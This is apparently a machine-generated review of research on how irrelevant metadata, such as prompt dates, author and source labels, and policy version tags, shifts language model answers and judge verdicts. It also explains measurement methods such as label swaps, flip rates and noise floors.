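# How irrelevant metadata changes the outputs of large language models: dates, author labels and source names

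## What counts as irrelevant metadata and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and writes a response by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next piece of text is. People now use these models to grade essays, rank search results and serve as LLM judges, which score texts or choose the better of two. The texts usually come with metadata, which is information about a text that is not part of its content. Researchers have found, with many models and on many tasks, that changing only the metadata often changes the output.

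The metadata in these experiments is of ordinary kinds:

- Date: "Published 4 March 2019" above an article, or today's date in the first line of a prompt.
- Author: a surname, a nationality or a university under the title.
- Type of author: "written by a human", or the name of an AI model.
- Source: the web address or site name beside a search result.
- Filename: "essay_chatgpt.txt", with the essay inside.
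- Version number: "v3" on a report.
- Role: "moderator" beside a forum post.

Provenance cues are labels that identify who or what produced a text, or where it appeared. Metadata also includes dates and version numbers, which don't identify a source.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its whole input, metadata included, as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes its prediction from all of them. This is true even of a chat, which appears on the screen as separate turns. For models that had no chat format of their own, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, joined the turns into one text. The text began with the word "System" and the system prompt (instructions and facts that come before the user's message, and that the user often does not see), followed by "User" and the message, then "Assistant" and the reply. More elaborate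 formats put special markers between turns, but within a turn only the characters themselves distinguish a filename from the paragraph below it.

A prompt today also contains much text that the user never typed. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists passages from a document store, results from search tools, snippets of earlier conversation and records of the model's own intermediate steps. The passages from a document store are part of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. Each document can come with its title, address and date.

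Any of these tokens can change the prediction, whether or not it is relevant to the question. Kukreja and colleagues put various short texts before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the logit of "Berlin", the raw score from which the model computes that word's probability. A sentence that states the answer raised the logit by 4.8. "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich (2.6). If another word's logit stays the same, a drop of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" against that word to about a tenth of what they were.

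Part of the cause lies in the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the next word will appear. In five fairly small open models, the newest from 2024, Kukreja and colleagues found heads that shift some of their attention to the irrelevant sentence and then contribute less to the right answer, mainly because they draw less from the question. Blocking about ten such heads per model from reading the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy over four tasks. The rest of the loss has other causes.

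### When a label is irrelevant

Not every reaction to a label is a mistake. Let Q be the claim in question, C the content of a text and L the label on it. The label is irrelevant to Q given C if

P(Q | C, L) = P(Q | C).

The equation means that once a reader knows the content, the label should not change the answer. The probabilities are those of a careful reasoner, and an experiment tests whether the model's output satisfies the equation.

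An older name for this relation is *screening off*, which an entry on the forum LessWrong defines with the same formula. One piece of evidence screens off another if, once we know the first, learning the second doesn't change how likely the hypothesis is. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of a sprinkler that tends to run at night. Pavement is therefore more likely to be slippery at night, but someone who already knows whether the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day. Yudkowsky compares the time of day to an expert's authority and the sprinkler to the expert's arguments, and concludes that someone who fully knows the arguments has very little left to learn from the authority.

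A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that by rearranging a few words he could make an equally plausible case that authority screens off evidence. Answering him requires the order of causes as well as the formula. Where the truth of a claim shapes the arguments for it, and those arguments shape the expert's opinion, the opinion adds no evidence beyond the arguments. If the expert also knows relevant things that the written argument leaves out, the name on the text still has some value as evidence.

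Whether a label is relevant depends on the question as much as on the label itself. If a text says who is prime minister of some country, the date "2015" on it matters a great deal to the question of who holds the office today. The same date on a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational has no bearing on whether the proof is valid, because every step is on the page. The date would matter again if the question were who found the proof first.

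Relevance is a matter of degree, which Bayes' rule makes precise. A label is irrelevant to a claim if it is equally likely to appear on a text whether the claim is true or false. The further the ratio of those two likelihoods is from 1, the more the label should count. Suppose a claim seems 50% likely to be true based on its content, and a certain journal's name is 1.2 times as likely to appear on a true claim of this sort as on a false one. The name should then raise the probability to about 55%. A model that goes to 70% has behaved as if the ratio were 2.3. A model can therefore give too much weight to a label even when the label is real evidence, as source names are when sources of unequal reliability disagree.

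The word "knows" in the definition raises a harder problem. A reader who has a proof but cannot follow it does not know its content in the sense the definition requires, so the author's reputation is informative to that reader. A model may be in the same position with a text it cannot check. A label effect is therefore easier to interpret as a fault when the content plainly settles the matter, or when the label could not be informative to anyone.

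### The label swap

The standard test is the label swap, in which the experimenter exchanges or replaces the labels on texts without changing the texts, then compares the model's outputs.

To measure the effect of metadata, the rest of the prompt has to stay fixed, but prompts meant to differ only in metadata can also differ in other ways. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) checked 9,450 prompts about people of different ages, genders and races, sorted into 1,890 groups that should have differed only by race. After the race terms were removed and "a" and "an" were corrected, the prompts in 1,729 groups (91.48%) still differed in wording. If a model answers two such prompts differently, it is unclear whether the race term or the other wording caused the difference.

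*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) changes the text, the surname and year, and the list order in separate parts of one experiment. When the text moves to a different record, the surname, year and position in the list stay the same. The researchers compared the prompts byte by byte before sending any to a model. The larger design changed 14,400 text entries and nothing else.

Content can also reveal the original label, since a news snippet often names its own newspaper. Changing only the address above the snippet then creates a contradiction. For its source swap, *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) replaced every mention of the source in the title and snippet with "the website" and displayed the assigned source only in the address field.

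Next, the labels need counterbalancing. Models that choose between two items may favour the first or the second position whatever stands there, and one of the items may simply be better. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) handles the second difficulty by running each pair of responses twice, with the two labels in opposite assignments and with the same wording, punctuation and capital letters throughout. *Source Preference in the Wild* also reverses the order of the items, which gives four presentations of items X and Y with sources A and B:

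| Presentation | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, from A | Y, from B |
| 2 | Y, from B | X, from A |
| 3 | X, from B | Y, from A |
| 4 | Y, from A | X, from B |

Each item appears once with each source in each position, so averaging over the four combinations cancels out the effects of position and item quality.

When a label names an author, its effect must be separated from that of the true author, because a judge might recognise and prefer a style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) does this by showing work from each of two sources under either label. The two sources' average scores were 4.92 and 4.91 when the label credited the judge itself, and 4.50 and 4.48 when it credited another author. The researchers had matched the sources for quality, so the tiny differences between them are expected, and the difference of about 0.4 between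 the labelling conditions is due to the label. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) uses a simpler method in its first experiment, in which one person wrote all the texts.

Swapping one label for another measures only the difference between their effects. If an essay scores 7 when labeled as a person's work and 6 when labeled as a machine's, the first label may have raised the score, or the second may have lowered it. The blind condition, in which the model is given the text with no label, provides a baseline for measuring each label's effect. This baseline is imperfect because removing a label also shortens the prompt, so a neutral label of the same length is a useful second baseline.

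Finally, the experimenter runs each input again, because the outputs will vary somewhat even when the inputs are identical. A label effect means little until we compare it with that variation.

### Flip rate and net shift

Two common measures of a label's effect are the flip rate and the net shift. The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes when only the metadata changes. The net shift is the change in an average score or choice rate between two label conditions, so flips in opposite directions cancel out.

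Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of texts and, in the blind condition, picks the first text in 60 of them. The experimenter then puts a flattering label on the second text in each pair. The choice moves from the first text to the second in 30 pairs and from the second to the first in 10. The judge now picks the first text in 60 − 30 + 10 = 40 pairs, so the net shift is 20 percentage points. The flip rate is 40%, since 40 of the 100 choices changed.

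If a is the share of items that move towards the label and b the share that move away, the flip rate is a + b and the net shift is a − b. When a and b are both 20%, the flip rate is 40% and the net shift is zero, so the judge is unstable but has no preference. When a is 20% and b is zero, both measures are 20% and every change is towards the label. Readers need both measures to calculate a and b, because different combinations of a and b can give the same flip rate or the same net shift.

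In the worked example, the split of 30 flips to 10 is good evidence of a preference. If the label had only changed answers at random, the 40 flips would have split about 20 each way, with a standard deviation of roughly 3, so the observed split is more than three standard deviations from even. The 10 contrary flips suggest that some of the 30 were random too, which makes the net shift the better estimate of the label's effect. Neither the flip count nor the net shift shows whether the judge's written reasons mention the label, so some experiments also report a cue acknowledgement rate.

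### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much outputs vary when the same input is repeated, or when it is changed in a way that carries no information. Repeating the input unchanged gives the lowest floor. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program then draws one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). Outputs vary even at temperature zero, where the program should always choose the most likely token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs at that setting in about 24% of repeated runs for gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for llama3.1-8b. Both are older models, and the figures count any difference in the text, most of which would not change a verdict. Close calls are the main concern, because *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026)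 found that run-to-run variation in token probabilities is negligible near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the sampling of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise, and comparing two conditions on the same questions usually reduces data noise. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of a 164-question coding test. The gap between their scores must be 11 points to reach the usual threshold of significance if the comparison ignores pairing, but only 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. A large part of the label swap's appeal is that it always compares the same questions under different labels.

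Repetition alone doesn't account for the tokens a label adds, which may disturb an answer whatever they mean. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured this effect almost in isolation. They made pseudo-words from random letters, strung them into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each, and put these before questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and two open-ended ones, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified. They used up to 500 questions from each benchmark and tested eight models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They ran each question 20 times without a context and 20 times with one, using each of the ten contexts twice.

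For each question they took the change in the share of correct answers. The plain average of these changes is a net shift in accuracy. The average of their absolute values they call instability, and the average loss in the worst-hit tenth of questions they call worst-tail degradation. The results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points after the first column:

| Model | Accuracy without context (%) | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
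|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

In the clearest case, gpt-4.1's average did not change, but its score on the worst tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points. gpt-5.5's average changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. Small average changes were common but not universal. gemini-3.1-flash-lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, with an instability of 13.6, the highest in the experiment.

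Instability differs slightly from a flip rate. If a model always gave the same answer to the same input, and there were only one context, the two would match except for changes from one wrong answer to another. But Zhang and colleagues average over the ten contexts before taking the absolute value, so a question that some contexts help and others hurt can look steady. If anything, this averaging makes the figures too low. The researchers also subtract a noise floor from the raw figures before publishing them. To estimate it, they drew mock "with" and "without" groups from the same context-free runs and computed the instability that chance alone would produce. For gpt-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, the raw figure was 4.2 and the floor was 2.8, so chance accounted for two thirds of the apparent effect.

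The remaining changes were real but hard to predict. On MMLU-Pro, changes measured on separate halves of a single model's runs agreed well (0.73), but changes in one model had no correlation with those in another (a mean of 0.00). Changes were somewhat larger on questions where a model was already uncertain, but in no particular direction. Contexts of only 10 tokens, about the length of a filename or byline, also produced instability in the models tested. Step-by-step reasoning reduced gpt-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

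*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that are less artificial than pseudo-words and closer to those users make by accident: typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around a question, added personas and paraphrases. It splits the variance of a model's right and wrong answers into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from the model answering the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. Suppose a model is given two questions in four wordings each, and gets the first right every time and the second right twice. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 lies between the questions and 0.125 within them, so the score is two thirds.

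For most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, the prompt's share of the variance was around one half. For two commercial models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it was above one quarter. In their worst word-level variant, these two lost 9.3 and 6.5 points of accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Each question ran only once per wording, so the prompt's share includes run-to-run noise, and Romanou and colleagues call it an upper bound. The share can also mislead by itself, because a model that is nearly always right has little variance, and a few answers that flip between right and wrong can make up much of it.

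In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of changing one attribute of a person with the effect of paraphrasing the text. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, close to the 14.1% it changed when they paraphrased one sentence. In a second dataset, on medical triage, 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the tokens. This suggests that variation between repeated runs is too low a baseline, though a paraphrase may be too high a one because rewording can shift the meaning a little. Yang and colleagues interpret their null results as a failure to tell the two effects apart, which is weaker than proof that gender had no effect.

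The same method does find preferences, including ones that the flip rate nearly misses. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Across 4,472 biographies, changing the person to a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The log-odds varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so this shift seldom changed the answer, and the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrasing. Detecting such a small, consistent shift requires the model's token probabilities. Claude and some other commercial models do not expose them, so tests of those models have to rely on flips and average scores.

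## The current date and other header lines in a prompt

The current date is unusual metadata because it changes every day without anyone editing the prompt. Companies that serve language models often write the date above the user's system prompt so the model can answer questions about "today" or "last week". Chat templates, the fixed text that software wraps around each message, can also insert it automatically, as those of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS do. Qwen3's template has no date, but *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 gave the current date through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, with an empty system prompt and no internet connection. The provider had evidently added it. Someone who runs the same benchmark on different days may therefore be sending different prompts.

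Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models on each date of 2024, putting the date after "Current date:" in the system prompt and keeping everything else fixed. They used three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge), the maths word problems of GSM8K, the Python exercises of HumanEval, and translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech. In the multiple-choice tests, they took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer, which avoided random sampling. They also had GPT-OSS 120B check whether any question depended on the date, and it flagged none.

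The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst date, in percentage points:

| Model | Multiple choice (average of three tests) | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.88 | 9.85 | 7.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.22 | 7.58 | 5.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.22 | 8.33 | 6.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.14 | 3.03 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.11 | 6.06 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.85 | 4.55 | 1.83 |
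| Phi-4 14B | 1.75 | 3.03 | 1.83 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.46 | 12.88 | 7.32 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.03 | 14.42 | 6.71 |
| Average | 2.52 | 7.75 | 4.81 |

Gaps of this size can reorder a leaderboard. With the date set to 26 June 2024, Qwen3-Next ranked first on MMLU and GPT-OSS 120B second. Changing the date to 27 June swapped the two and moved Llama 3.1 70B from fifth to third. With no date in the prompt, the top two models score 82.6% and 83.3%, so a shift of less than one point is enough to reverse them. This comparison covers only one pair of dates, so it doesn't show how often the rankings change.

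### No date is better than another

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked the multiple-choice results for signs that models consistently do better on certain dates, such as in spring or on the first of the month. Across the 27 combinations of model and test, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. They then compared one model's scores on two tests, and two models' scores on one test. Those correlations also centred on zero, and both scores fell on the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

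Individual trends over the year ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, a wider range than chance should produce with 366 dates. Some models did drift on some tests, perhaps because neighbouring dates share most of their characters. But the drifts had no common direction, so they don't help in choosing a date for a new model or a new test. Changing the date changes the results unpredictably, although the same date gives the same answers each time.

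The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was unsure of. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed. In some models, however, confidence is a poor predictor of which answers will change. Gemma 3 4B gave an average probability of 89% even to the answers that changed.

### How one token changes the final answer

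In a multiple-choice test of this kind, the date can change the result only at the token for the option letter, whereas in a maths problem it can do so at any of hundreds of tokens. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can alter the rest of the solution. If "First" and "Let" are almost equally probable as the opening word, a new date may tip the choice from one to the other. The model may then set the problem up differently, and may make or avoid an arithmetic slip as a result. If the date had only a 0.1% chance of changing any given token, about a quarter of 300-token solutions would diverge somewhere (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26), though many of those would still reach the same answer.

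Llama 3.1 8B's scores on MMLU varied more across dates when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. They had hoped it would reduce the variation, and they tried it with only this model. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang had found the opposite with gpt-4.1, whose instability fell when it reasoned.

The conflict may come from how the two groups handled sampling. Zhang and colleagues ran each question many times and subtracted a noise floor. For all tasks with longer answers, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sampled tokens at random with a fixed seed, the number that determines the draws. Repeating a prompt then gives an identical answer, so they infer that any remaining variation must come from the date. But once a new date has changed one token, the later draws apply to a different text, and the rest of the answer can vary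 much as it would with a new seed. Some of the variation on GSM8K, HumanEval and translation may therefore be ordinary sampling noise triggered by the date. Keeping the date fixed and varying the seed would show how much of it is. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem.

Putting five worked examples in the prompt, another remedy they tried, lowered the average multiple-choice gap only from 2.52 to 2.27 points.

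### How large the effect is

The headline figures compare the best and worst of 366 dates, and that gap grows with the number of dates tried. On a test of 132 maths problems, a model might always get the same result on 119 and have an independent 50% chance of solving each of the other 13 whenever the date changes. Two dates picked at random would then differ by about 1.5 percentage points on average. The best and worst dates of a week would differ by nearly 4 points, and those of a whole year by about 7.6, close to the average gap on GSM8K.

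The 132 in this example comes from the published results. The appendix to *Dating the Model* lists the datasets at full size, with 14,042 questions for MMLU, 1,319 for GSM8K and 1,172 for ARC-Challenge. But scores on a test of n questions can differ only by multiples of 1/n, and nearly all the GSM8K gaps are multiples of 1/132. Most MMLU gaps are multiples of 1/285, which would be five questions from each of the test's 57 subjects, and the ARC-Challenge gaps fit steps of about 1/300. This suggests that the researchers used subsets. If so, the average MMLU gap of 2.3 points comes from six or seven questions. If the date affects each question independently, that gap would shrink to roughly 0.3 points on all 14,042 questions, and the GSM8K gap would fall to about 2.5 points on the full test. The full GPQA and HumanEval tests have only 198 and 164 questions, so people who use them do face gaps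 of the size reported.

The largest multiple-choice gap is 6.06 points, for GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA. The GPT-OSS models normally reason before answering, but here they had to give the letter immediately. Without a date, the 120B model scored 32.3%, well below the smaller GPT-OSS model's 43.9% and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When a model scores this close to guessing, a small change could alter many of its answers.

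A fairer measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, because it doesn't keep growing as more dates are tried. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report it for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, both for accuracy and for calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy:

| What changed | Settings tried | Variation in accuracy | Variation in calibration error |
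|---|---|---|---|
| Date | every day of 2024 | 0.78% | 2.56% |
| Batch size (prompts processed together) | 8 | 0.61% | 2.00% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% | 2.54% |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 | 0.48% | 1.60% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% | 3.12% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% | 3.54% |

This model's accuracy is around 67%, so a standard deviation of 0.78% is about half a point, a quarter of the 2.11-point gap between its best and worst dates. The researchers conclude that the date matters more than batch size, precision or hardware. That is a strong conclusion to draw from eight batch sizes, three precisions and three hardware settings, and the date and numerical precision affect calibration error almost equally. Rewording the system prompt changed accuracy exactly as much as changing the date did. In a preliminary trial, varying the user's location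 in the system prompt had a similar effect. The date seems to work like any other small edit to the system prompt, except that it changes daily and the user doesn't see it.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) relies less on extremes. It measures how much each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 shifts the model's output probabilities, and compares that shift with a noise floor obtained by scoring the baseline date again. For a shortlist of dates, it applies McNemar's test, which uses only the questions the model answers correctly with one date and incorrectly with the other, to check whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain.

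### A week with GPT-5.1

From 3 to 9 December 2025, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested a commercial model, GPT-5.1, on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI adds the date on its servers, so the researchers left the system prompt empty and waited for the date to change. Accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points, or about eight questions. They ran each test twice a day, and the two scores always matched, so run-to-run variation is an unlikely cause.

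Scores that match within a day don't rule out changes on the server between days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports what looks like such a change in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each day the researchers gave the model the same prompts and also asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. On some days it answered August instead of January. On those days its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71.0, and it rated the magnitude of proposed reforms at 3.41 instead of 3.67 on a five-point scale. The researchers suspect that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues requested a specific dated version of GPT-5.1, which makes a swapped model less likely in their case. Still, one week of data can't separate the effect of the date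 in the prompt from that of anything else that changed that day.

### The winter-break test of 2023

An older experiment was said to show that the date shifts a model's output in a particular direction. Late in 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was telling them to do the work themselves. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people put off work in December.

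Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, gave GPT-4 Turbo one programming task under two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other December, and collected 477 answers for each. According to his post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, which is 5% lower. Lynch's t-test gave a p-value of about 2 in 10 million. These figures imply a standard deviation of around 630, so the two sets of answers overlapped heavily. If lengths followed a bell curve, a random May answer would be longer than a random December answer about 59% of the time.

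Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected to Lynch's t-test because the answer lengths did not follow a bell curve, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*. With 477 answers per group, this matters less than it would in a small sample. Arawjo's failure to replicate the result is stronger evidence against it. Science Times (2023) quotes his update that he still could not reproduce it at N=240. If he meant 240 answers per month, a real difference of the size Lynch reported should have reached significance about 95% of the time.

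Matei Zaharia, a Berkeley computer scientist and chief technology officer of the software company Databricks, told CIO Dive that December text in the training data might be less detailed, but that such a small difference could also be due to chance. Lynch's p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap between his two prompts. But it doesn't show that the season caused the gap, because he used only one prompt for each month and any two dates may produce slightly different output. Testing the winter-break idea would require many dates in each month. *Dating the Model* tested that many and found no common trend over the year, but it measured accuracy, not length.

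### Version tags on a safety policy

Administrative notes are another kind of header line. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) added them to a written policy, then gave LLM judges the policy and a record of an AI agent's actions and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. The policy lists six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorisation. One example puts "v2.3, reviewed Q4 2025" before a rule and a log entry with an evaluator's ID and a timestamp after it, neither of which changes what the policy forbids.

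Each judge assessed 200 records. The last column gives the noise floor, which the researchers measured on a somewhat different set of records:

| Judge | Verdicts changed by the notes | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Disagreement between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 16 | 5 | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 7 | 0 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9 | 1 | 5.0% |
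| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 3 | 2 | 1.1% |

A real change to the rules had a much larger effect. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the same judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts.

Many of the flips in the table could be random variation between runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict as often between identical runs as it did after the notes were added. When Weng and colleagues later remeasured the rerun disagreement rate, Gemini 3 Flash's rate had risen to 4.8%, above its flip rate with the notes. They subtract the rerun disagreement rate from their results for reworded policies, but not from their results for added notes.

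The direction of the flips is harder to explain by random variation between runs. Two runs of the same prompt should disagree equally often in either direction, but 35 of the 43 flips here went from safe to unsafe. The split is too uneven to attribute to chance for every judge except Gemini 3 Flash, according to an exact binomial test.

Weng and colleagues define the reference verdict for each record as the majority of three runs, which complicates the result. If most close cases lean towards safe, the majority will usually be safe, so a single new run that disagrees with it will usually come out unsafe, with or without the notes. Comparing one more run of the plain policy with the same majority would show how large this bias is. The bias is probably not the whole explanation, since a rewrite that put the safe conditions first pushed three of the four judges towards safe.

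Weng and colleagues suggest that version numbers and review notes make a policy look stricter, but their design can't test this because it doesn't include neutral text of the same length. Of GPT-5.4-mini's 21 flips, 14 were on records for which the strict and lenient human labels agreed, so the flips were not confined to borderline cases. All four judges are small, cheap models. The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often when policies were reworded than in reruns, but the published results for added notes don't include it.

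### Removing or fixing the date

For evaluations, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend deleting the date from the chat template and leaving the rest unchanged. If that is impossible, they advise using one fixed date and reporting it with the results. Deleting the date does not appear to hurt performance, since every model's multiple-choice accuracy without a date fell within its range across the dates of 2024.

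Either step makes a score easier to reproduce but not more accurate. A prompt with no date is still only one wording, and another might change the model's close decisions enough to erase a one-point lead. Averaging scores over several dates works better. If the dates affect the score independently, an average over ten dates varies about a third as much as a single score.

Researchers who test a commercial model can't remove a date that the provider adds on its own servers, but they can spread their runs over several days and report which days they used. Testing every model on the same day doesn't solve the problem, because the same date affects different models' outputs in unrelated ways.

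## Dates, site names and role words on retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, every passage can have its own date, web address and introductory word. These labels matter most when passages disagree, because the model then has to choose which one to follow.

Software attaches the labels before the model reads anything. One program strips the layout from the pages that a search has found and often cuts the text into chunks. A template, which the developer writes once, then sets out each chunk for the prompt. One passage might arrive like this:

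| Line in the prompt | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Reference: | the developer's template |
| Title: The PantheraX genome project | the page |
| Published: 2024-04-01 | the page's code or the search service |
| Source: (the page's web address) | the search result |
| The text of the passage | the page |

A developer can delete the date line, or replace "Reference" with "Example", in a few seconds. At the time Chiang and Lee (2024) tested the effect of keeping more metadata, in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, most systems kept only the title and text. Search tools can supply dates, but not always the date a page was written. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* that the services Diffbot and Firecrawl return times at which software fetched a page.

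### Two pages that disagree

Chiang and Lee had GPT-4 invent 125 yes/no questions about things that don't exist, so that the models would not already favor either answer. One question asks whether the "PantheraX genome project" has edited leopards' genes to prevent a disease. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a page of about 500 words supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", with no specific dates in either. A line under the title dated one page 1 April 2020 and the other 1 April 2024. The label swap exchanged these two dates.

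The models saw each pair of pages in both orders, and an answer counted as "no" only if the model said no both times. Some prompts also told the model that today was 30 April 2024. The table covers the runs in which the models had to answer with a single word. The second and third columns give the percentage of "no" answers when the prompt included today's date. The last three give the net shift in percentage points, towards the newer page or towards the page from Wikipedia:

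| Model | "No" page newer | "Yes" page newer | Shift to newer page | Same, without today's date | Shift to Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.8 | 20.0 | 72.8 | 33.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.2 | 26.4 | 72.8 | 10.4 | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100.0 | 82.4 | 17.6 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2 | 32.8 | 66.4 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.2 | 54.4 | 44.8 | 12.0 | 4.8 |
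| Tulu 2 7B | 55.2 | 43.2 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 100.0 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two Llama 2 models gave almost the same answer whatever the dates, so a label could change little. Llama 2 7B still had a flip rate of 19.2%. It never answered "no" in both page orders, so all its flips were between "yes" in both orders and an answer that depended on which page came first.

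Stating today's date greatly increased the effect of the publication dates. One possible explanation is that every model's training data ended before 1 April 2024, so without today's date, a model may have had no good reason to treat 2024 as the recent past.

Chiang and Lee also ran tests where the models could explain their answers and could call the evidence inconclusive. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which makes the flip rates hard to interpret. GPT-4-turbo's flip rate was 68.0% when the dates were swapped and 31.2% when only the web addresses were. Much of that 31.2% is probably sampling noise, because swapping the addresses moved the share of "no" answers by just 3 points. Swapping the dates moved it by 25.6 points, and GPT-4 mentioned a date in 93.6% of its explanations, often calling one source more up to date.

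The effect was smaller on 355 real controversies with real web pages. When the prompt gave today's date and the models answered in one word, the shift towards the newer page was 13.0 points for GPT-4-turbo and 17.5 for Llama 3 70B. Chiang and Lee suspect the effect was smaller because the models already leaned towards one answer on these questions. Real pages may also differ more in quality than two pages that GPT-4 wrote to the same specification, which would leave fewer close cases in which a date could change the answer.

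### Web addresses and page design

In the source test, one page had a Wikipedia address and the other had the address of a personal WordPress blog. The shifts in the last column of the table are small and differ in direction. Claude 3 Sonnet moved 8.8 points towards the WordPress page when the prompt gave the pages' addresses, but 6.4 points towards the Wikipedia page when it gave the sites' names. When the models explained their answers, the source had no significant effect on any model. A second pair of sites, CNN and the false-news site NaturalNews, gave similar results.

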